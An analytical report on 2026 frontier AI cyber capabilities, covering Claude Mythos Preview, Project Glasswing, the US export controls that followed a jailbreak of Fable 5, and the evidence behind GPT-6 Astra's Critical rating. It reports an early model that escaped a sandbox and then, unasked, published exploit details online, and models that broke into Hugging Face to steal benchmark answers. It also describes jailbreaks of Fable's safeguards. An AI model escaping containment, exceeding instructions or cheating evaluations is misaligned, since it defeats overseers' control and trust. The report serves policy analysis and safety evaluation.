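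Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic used from the public Cybench set, in all ten trials of each. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from descriptions, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that separates virtual machines from their host, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Outside testers, whom the system card does not name, reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small company networks with weak security by itself. But it could not finish a test environment that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

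These mixed results would have been hard to rate under OpenAI's wording. The model built zero-day exploits for several operating systems and browsers without human help, which comes close to meeting the exploit condition for Critical. But it failed against the patched sandbox, which is a reason to doubt that it could do this to "many" hardened systems.

In a test of an early version of the model, a simulated user told it to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, after building an exploit that gave it broad internet access. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites. It did not access its own files or Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic says it has not seen misbehaviour this severe in the final version.

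### Who got access, and for what

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations would receive the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic looked for organisations that build or maintain software that many others depend on. The hospital would not have qualified, but the company behind its upload program might have, if enough hospitals used the program.

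The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). It offered up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

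Anthropic relied on vetting more than on filters. Automated monitors sorted worrying requests into three kinds: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and usually harmless uses such as finding flaws. The monitors did not block any of these for Glasswing partners. This makes sense for defenders, who often need an exploit to prove that a flaw matters, but it means that no automatic barrier would have stopped a dishonest employee at a partner.

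Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements. They included suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic selected them after working with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Its criterion was now more explicit, as it chose organisations where it judged that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

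### What outsiders could confirm

In April, Anthropic based its claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws on a small sample. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reported a much larger sample. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. The two samples measure slightly different things, but the second is a good reason to discount the severity claims made at launch. It is also good evidence that the model found more than a thousand serious flaws.

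Some partners reported their own results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Mozilla's figure is especially useful because Mozilla maintains the browser and considered the flaws worth fixing. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

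XBOW, a security company with its own benchmark for attacks on web applications, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" and praised its precision relative to the number of tokens it used. Anthropic chose which parts of this outside assessment to quote. The benchmark covers only web software, and a comparison with earlier models doesn't show how the new one would perform against a defended network. Mythos Preview also ranked first on two academic benchmarks for building exploits, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

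AISI found a marked improvement in multi-step attacks but left open whether the model could reliably attack hardened networks on its own. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* misreported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

### Whether withholding helped

thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to the general public would have given attackers zero-days for essentially all software. Giving it to software maintainers first let them find and fix the same flaws before others could look for them.

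Some sceptics think the danger was overstated. Mohammad Ahmad takes a moderate version of this view in an article summarised in WVU E-News' *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (2026). The view has some merit, because security teams already knew the advice that AISI gave defenders. According to The Decoder, a technology news site that asked in April whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release, AISI advised them to patch regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. But old advice can become more urgent, and many organisations did not follow it even when an expert needed weeks to find a new flaw.

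Others saw the announcement as marketing, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic stood to earn money from Glasswing partners once their credits ran out. The charge was hard to rebut at first because details of the unpatched flaws were secret. Mozilla has since fixed real flaws, which is evidence against the idea that the danger was mainly a sales pitch. Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release, though it could still have had commercial motives.

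A more practical objection is that withholding Mythos Preview kept the ability scarce only briefly, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored about as well on cyber tests. This objection has force, but test scores don't capture the whole ability. Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks, which capture-the-flag exercises measure poorly. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model that OpenAI ran on its own computers, so OpenAI could refuse requests, monitor users and close accounts. Attackers had to get past those controls every time they used it.

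Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no such controls. Users can remove a model's refusals, and the developer can't see what they do with it. The model may also refuse little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. The date when open-weight models catch up is therefore a better measure of how long withholding can work, as long as developers of closed models keep effective safeguards in place.

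On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That period runs from mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The timing suggests that GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview, but this depends on whether the "frontier" in the comparison includes a model that the public could not use. The estimate also comes from an index of cyber ability, and a model can match another on an index while being worse at chaining exploits.

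Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study found a lag of about 5.7 months. Together, these estimates suggest that a comparable model will be free to download roughly half a year after a model is restricted. Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. On Epoch's estimate, an open-weight model may have reached that level by October.

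A half-year head start helps only if defenders can fix flaws in that time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. The number was low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun, and Anthropic thought its count missed some fixes. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, and it had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Large companies that scan their own code can move faster than volunteers, so the head start probably helped most the partners that already had large security teams.

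Patches can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could use security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. Even a hospital that installs updates within hours would have been exposed, because Mozilla had not yet released the update.

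Withholding Mythos Preview therefore seems to have been worthwhile, though less so than the phrase "buying time" implies. Thousands of flaws were found while relatively few people had the strongest tool for exploiting them. It is much less clear how many were fixed on users' machines before open-weight models caught up, and how much safer anyone became depends on that number.

### Two versions of later models

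In April, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and to offer models like Mythos widely once the safeguards were good enough. On 2 June, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that strong. Yet by the end of June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them had interrupted access to both.

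Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, launched in November 2026. Fable is the general version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber tasks, and Mythos is for approved users. The Mythos Preview system card set out a plan for general releases to block prohibited uses, as well as high-risk uses in many or most cases. Under those rules, a programmer at the company behind the upload program could ask the general version to look for flaws in the code, but it would usually refuse to provide a working exploit. A vetted tester using the restricted version could get the exploit too.

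Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under an expanded Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic, the programme offers "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning automated filters stop fewer requests. Every level includes Anthropic's most capable models, which at the time were Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and new models are to be added. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

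These levels classify users, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical classify models. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so neither Fable 5.2 nor Mythos 5.2 can have a cyber rating under it. Any formal tier would have to come from the compliance framework.

The arrangement depends on how well Fable's filters resist jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks unlock only a minor behaviour and would matter little here, but one that unlocked a wide range of hacking tasks would give ordinary Fable customers much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Anthropic has proposed a scale for describing the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can discuss the risk in the same terms, and has asked for criticism of the draft.

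## The US government's access restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic drafted its jailbreak scale after a dispute over one jailbreak took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for more than two weeks. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using either model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the family of models that includes Sol. Neither the legal order nor the request seems to have depended on the company's own risk tier.

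### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing such models before release. The scheme did not exist yet, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic its launch would be the first test case. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic told Axios the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and the government did not object.

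On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The administration had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to DigitalToday. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to do so and received no details of the threat. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to GDN Online. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything.

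The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

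### What the jailbreak gave away

Lutnick's letter did not describe the threat. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the report's method as essentially asking Fable to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

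Officials described a far more serious problem, telling Fox Business that the workaround gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. The public evidence favours Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied most of it. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions normal defenders would ask.

Attackers can ask those questions too. If the company behind the hospital's upload program asks Fable to fix its code, the answer shows where the missing check is. An attacker with a copy of the code could make the same request and write the exploit themselves. Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests of this kind, including some it considered harmless, to leave a margin for error. Amazon's method got requests within that margin past the filters, which were meant to block them, but the user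 gained nothing that weaker models couldn't provide.

Tests by AISI better support the government's concern. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on 9 June that the team had jailbroken Fable for single questions within a few hours. After two more days of testing, the jailbreak sometimes worked for malicious tasks that involved several steps and the use of tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic said nobody had found a complete one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether AISI's work had contributed to the order.

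The government was also concerned about China, which may explain why it used export controls to deal with a faulty filter. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened such controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a foreign company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked that access without needing the threat. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model through distillation (training another model on its answers).

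### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

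However, the order also covered citizens of every US ally, including Canada and Britain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic's customers don't receive the model. The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US as a "deemed export". A customer who types a question and reads the answer sees neither the source code nor the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate such access, which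 suggests that the department lacked the power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether distillation could save the government's case. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking enough questions, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. The essay responds that people can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs. This is a good legal objection, but it doesn't resolve the security concern. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

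Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what standard Commerce had applied and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that letters like Commerce's did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

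The immediate problem for allies was the loss of a defensive tool. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown stunted their cyber capabilities. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the shutdown also conflicted with the administration's programme for selling American AI to friendly countries. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would halt across the industry. Andrew Reddie, a researcher at Berkeley, similarly argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that no developer can make a useful model impossible to jailbreak, so the government needs to say how much imperfection it will accept.

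### How the order ended

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed offline until Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued to overturn the requirement a week earlier. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. Even after the order ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos to more Glasswing partners.

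In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, weakness in the old safeguards is unlikely to be the whole reason for the shutdown. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

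The proposed jailbreak scale came out of the same negotiations. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure because it adds little beyond existing tools, which was Anthropic's main argument on 12 June. The scale therefore favours Anthropic's position in the dispute, although Amazon is helping to draft it.

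### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI began discussing GPT-5.6 with the government before the Anthropic order. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request became public on 25 June, and OpenAI began the limited preview the next day.

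*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that OpenAI was limiting the preview at the government's request and had shared the participants' identities with officials. OpenAI cited no order or statute. According to The Information, Altman described closer control in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The limits covered the cheaper Terra and Luna models as well as Sol. Everyone outside the approved group had to wait, whatever their nationality.

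A source told Axios that the government had stepped in to make sure the safeguards were adequate, because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's published results support the comparison. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI objected that this kind of access process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said the process should not become the long-term default. The company complied because it thought a short preview was the best route to a wide release.

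Sacks objected too, though he had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier. He warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The preview ended with a public launch on 9 July, after further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not specify them, so it is impossible to tell whether the delay made GPT-5.6 safer.

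### The government's own yardstick

Anthropic had no cyber tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy to assign to Fable or Mythos. OpenAI rated Sol High, but earlier models had received the same rating without a request from the government. OpenAI kept Sol below Critical after tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, in which Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

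Officials compared models with Mythos instead. One told Axios in June that any model at that level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler testified that the government "makes its own independent assessments" and that the Anthropic order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Company test results may have influenced officials, since OpenAI had shown them what GPT-5.6 could do. But a company's High or Critical rating does not appear to have determined either restriction.

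The government also weighed ability and safeguards differently in the two cases. Mythos-level ability was enough to prompt its request to OpenAI, without any reported jailbreak. Anthropic had already released a model with that ability, and the government acted when it began to doubt the filters.

### A voluntary process with export controls behind it

The current voluntary process is based on the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls for a classified test of cyber ability and makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

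The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. A White House official relied on this when GPT-5.6 launched, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order's statement covers only that section and leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce had claimed such a power over Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. One person familiar with the Anthropic case called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", which seems fair for any company that takes the threat seriously.

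The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but much of the industry was still unsure what it covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Several officials would share the review, and it was unclear whether allied governments could be trusted partners.

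The framework excludes open-weight models, which is a large gap if Epoch AI is right about how soon they catch up with closed models. The government could delay a closed model for a month and still have no process for an open-weight model that later matches it.

Companies had to work partly from memory because the White House did not let them copy the final text. In September, sources told Axios that they still didn't know how to begin the process, who would review a model or which models counted. One source said the government's definition of a new frontier model amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making one.

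### Whether Astra met the same demand

The government does not appear to have demanded similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The administration then reviewed the model, and Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process", according to AInauten.

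Astra also had a staged release in September, starting with organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. OpenAI described the staged release and the tighter limits on Astra's strongest cyber features as its own safety measures. It planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days, whereas GPT-5.6 had spent almost two weeks in restricted preview. OpenAI had attributed Sol's limits to officials but did not do so for Astra's, though officials may have asked for changes during the private review.

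## GPT-6 Astra: the evidence behind the first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 18 August it wrote of "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September it announced that Astra did. OpenAI published the test results in the system card on 3 September, the day it released the model. The results show that Astra is much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear that they satisfy OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical, mostly because of the word "many" in that definition.

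### The bar that Sol did not clear

OpenAI published no scores in August, but cited a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical. A test that Sol had failed earlier in the summer is the best guide to what OpenAI was looking for.

The test, called VulnLMP, gave Sol widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and enough computing power to follow many leads in parallel for days. Sol could not produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of the programs in their standard configurations, so OpenAI kept it at High. OpenAI blamed this failure more on weak judgement than on a lack of ideas, because Sol was poor at deciding which leads to pursue further and at turning a crash into something an attacker could control.

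That reasoning is sound for ruling a model out, because a model that has had a fair chance and can't break one hardened program can't break many. But breaking one doesn't show that it can break many, and OpenAI has never said how many successes it would take. Sol's failure therefore didn't settle how to rate a model whose results fall somewhere between "none" and "many", as Astra's published results do.

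OpenAI retired VulnLMP before publishing Astra's results and replaced it with newer automated tests and attacks supervised by experts, so readers can't compare the two models on the test that decided Sol's rating. OpenAI also dropped CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag exercises, on which Sol had scored 96.7%, because the strongest models now pass nearly all of both.

### Exploiting flaws that were already public

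Three of the six automated tests in Astra's system card measure whether a model can turn a flaw it has been told about into a working exploit.

*ExploitBench* contains 41 published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code sent by websites. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the fix. Graders look for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and its score combines the progress from all five. It gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt reaches the last stage. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Sol scored 78.5%, according to the security vendor Penligent.

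The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model succeeds at each attempt with probability p, and that all attempts are independent. Its chance of solving all 41 flaws at least once is

(1 − (1 − p)^5)^41

which reaches 50% when p is about 0.56. A model that fails almost half the time could therefore quite easily score 100%. Memory is a further problem, since these flaws are public and Astra solved one task by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI says the results may be inflated for this reason. It also notes that the target is only the browser's engine, without the rest of the protections that a browser has in normal use.

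To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than Sol, using far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days, although the test only required it to exploit the flaws it had been given. Memory of a published report can't explain those two, which makes them more persuasive than the perfect score on the original test. Still, 20 flaws in one engine is a narrow sample. The published results also come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI offers for defensive security work, not from the default version.

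*ExploitGym* is much broader. Its 869 challenges cover 502 flaws in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build an exploit that runs code on a remote machine and retrieves a flag. A second AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit, so a high score is harder to get than on ExploitBench.

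Astra beat Sol on ExploitGym, both in its best score and in its score for a given number of tokens. OpenAI says the token advantage was clearest on shorter solutions. The flaws are again public, though, and the scoring relies on an AI judge to catch shortcuts. In July, models taking this test broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, but OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version that stays offline throughout each run.

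### Finding flaws and reading programs

*SEC-bench Pro* tests the earlier step of finding a flaw. It contains 183 known flaws in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, the equivalent engine in Firefox. The model gets an old, vulnerable version of the code, with pointers to the relevant parts, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the input on that version, the repaired version and the latest version to check whether it triggers the right flaw.

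OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader often could not identify which part of the code had caused a failure, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate each case and suggested the same change to the benchmark's maintainer. Sol's system card used the old grader, so Sol's scores aren't comparable with Astra's. OpenAI's discussion of the test is almost entirely about grading and gives no headline score, so the test adds little to the case for a Critical rating.

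*SRE-Bench* measures reverse engineering, working out how a program operates without its source code. Attackers need this skill against most commercial products, whose makers keep the source private. The benchmark has 262 compiled programs, and a model must meet six objectives to get credit for each one. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and Sol 55.9%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

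All 262 programs in SRE-Bench are variations on 19 private ones, so a model should not have seen them in training. This makes SRE-Bench the cleanest of the public tests, though understanding one variation probably helps with the next. More importantly, no part of the benchmark requires a break-in, so a model could score 100% and still be unable to write an exploit.

*Sandbox Bench*, an internal test, is closer to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave the models the source code of 22 pieces of software, modelled on components of its own systems, and asked them to break in and retrieve a flag. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Sol succeeded on one target and Astra on 10: four of the five runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the 14 programs that read files, and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic.

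Even with only 22 targets, the gap is unlikely to be luck. If the two models were equally good and their results independent, a gap this wide would appear about four times in a thousand. But OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components. Its real systems surround the runtimes with further layers of protection, including hardened virtual machines. In the hospital example, Astra has shown that it can take over the program that reads the referral letters, but it would still be inside the sandbox.

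### The attacks that experts supervised

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from laboratory attacks on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and working copies of each target, and a few standard tools for studying software. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

Researchers who work with AI usually suggest ideas, point the model at parts of the code they know well, and stop it from wasting time on dead ends. OpenAI wanted to measure what Astra could do by itself, so it forbade its experts to do any of this and let them step in only for safety and to check results. Sol had failed even in campaigns that OpenAI describes as "supervised and redirected over time".

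The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The experts then found that the copy Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. For the attack to work, a victim would only have had to open a file in the browser.

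The second target was the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and written an exploit that gave an ordinary user administrator privileges. Such an exploit works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would first need another way into the hospital's server, but could then use the exploit to take full control.

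OpenAI's two accounts of the second attack differ slightly. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws, whereas the system card describes an exploit that used one. The difference hardly affects the rating, since in both accounts Astra gained full control of a hardened system. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct while OpenAI withholds the product names and technical details.

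OpenAI doesn't say how often Astra failed. It says its experts supervised "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and an operating system, and it describes one success on each of those two. It doesn't say how many runs these took, or whether Astra attacked other products without success. Two successes on two targets would be very strong evidence, much stronger than two on twenty, though even two on twenty would give the makers of those two products reason to worry.

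The attacks also took a lot of computing power. If all 64 assistants had worked on the browser for the full 41 hours, they would have put in a total of about 2,600 hours. A criminal might not be able to pay for that, but a government could, and the price will probably fall. The threshold is based on what a model can do and sets no limit on cost.

### What Irregular found

Irregular, the outside firm that tested Astra, reached a more mixed conclusion. Its main benchmark, FrontierCyber, tests models on current, real products such as phones, databases and browsers. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The model gets a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and proves success by retrieving a hidden value that is available only if the attack works. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, but others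 require a zero-day.

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular has to estimate each challenge's difficulty in advance because nobody knows what flaws the products contain. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so these estimates can't be very accurate. The Elite label is also an estimate. Zero successes in seven independent attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 35%, so Astra's seven failures don't show that it can't solve Elite challenges.

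The comparison with Sol is more reliable because Irregular tested both models on the same version of the benchmark. Irregular warns against comparing scores from different versions, since products get patched and new flaws become public. In an earlier round, OpenAI reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges, just under 10%, and Sol scored about five percentage points higher on the later version. The gap between Astra and Sol on the same version is 23 points.

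Several of Astra's successes were serious. It found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that let an attacker run commands on the server, and the flaw was still present in the latest release. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app that was allowed only to read text messages to change or delete them. It also broke into the engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that challenge. An attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox in an ordinary copy of the browser.

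Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI deserves credit for including the second finding in its system card, because it is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the Critical rating.

OpenAI's browser attack and Irregular's finding can both be right, although they seem to conflict. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 assistants, whereas Irregular reported testing in environments with no public internet. Irregular may also use "fully hardened" for a higher standard than OpenAI's "hardened", but neither company has published a definition. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* treats Irregular's results as evidence that Astra's ability has increased but still has limits,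 and warns readers not to confuse them with OpenAI's own trials.

Irregular also tested the models on multi-step attacks. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra also solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Its gains were smaller on Irregular's short exercises, called Atomic Challenges, because Sol was already good at most of them. In the evasion exercises, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%.

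Irregular's figures suggest that Astra is much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, at least in these exercises. The detection result deserves more attention, because the hospital with the better security team relies partly on people noticing an intruder.

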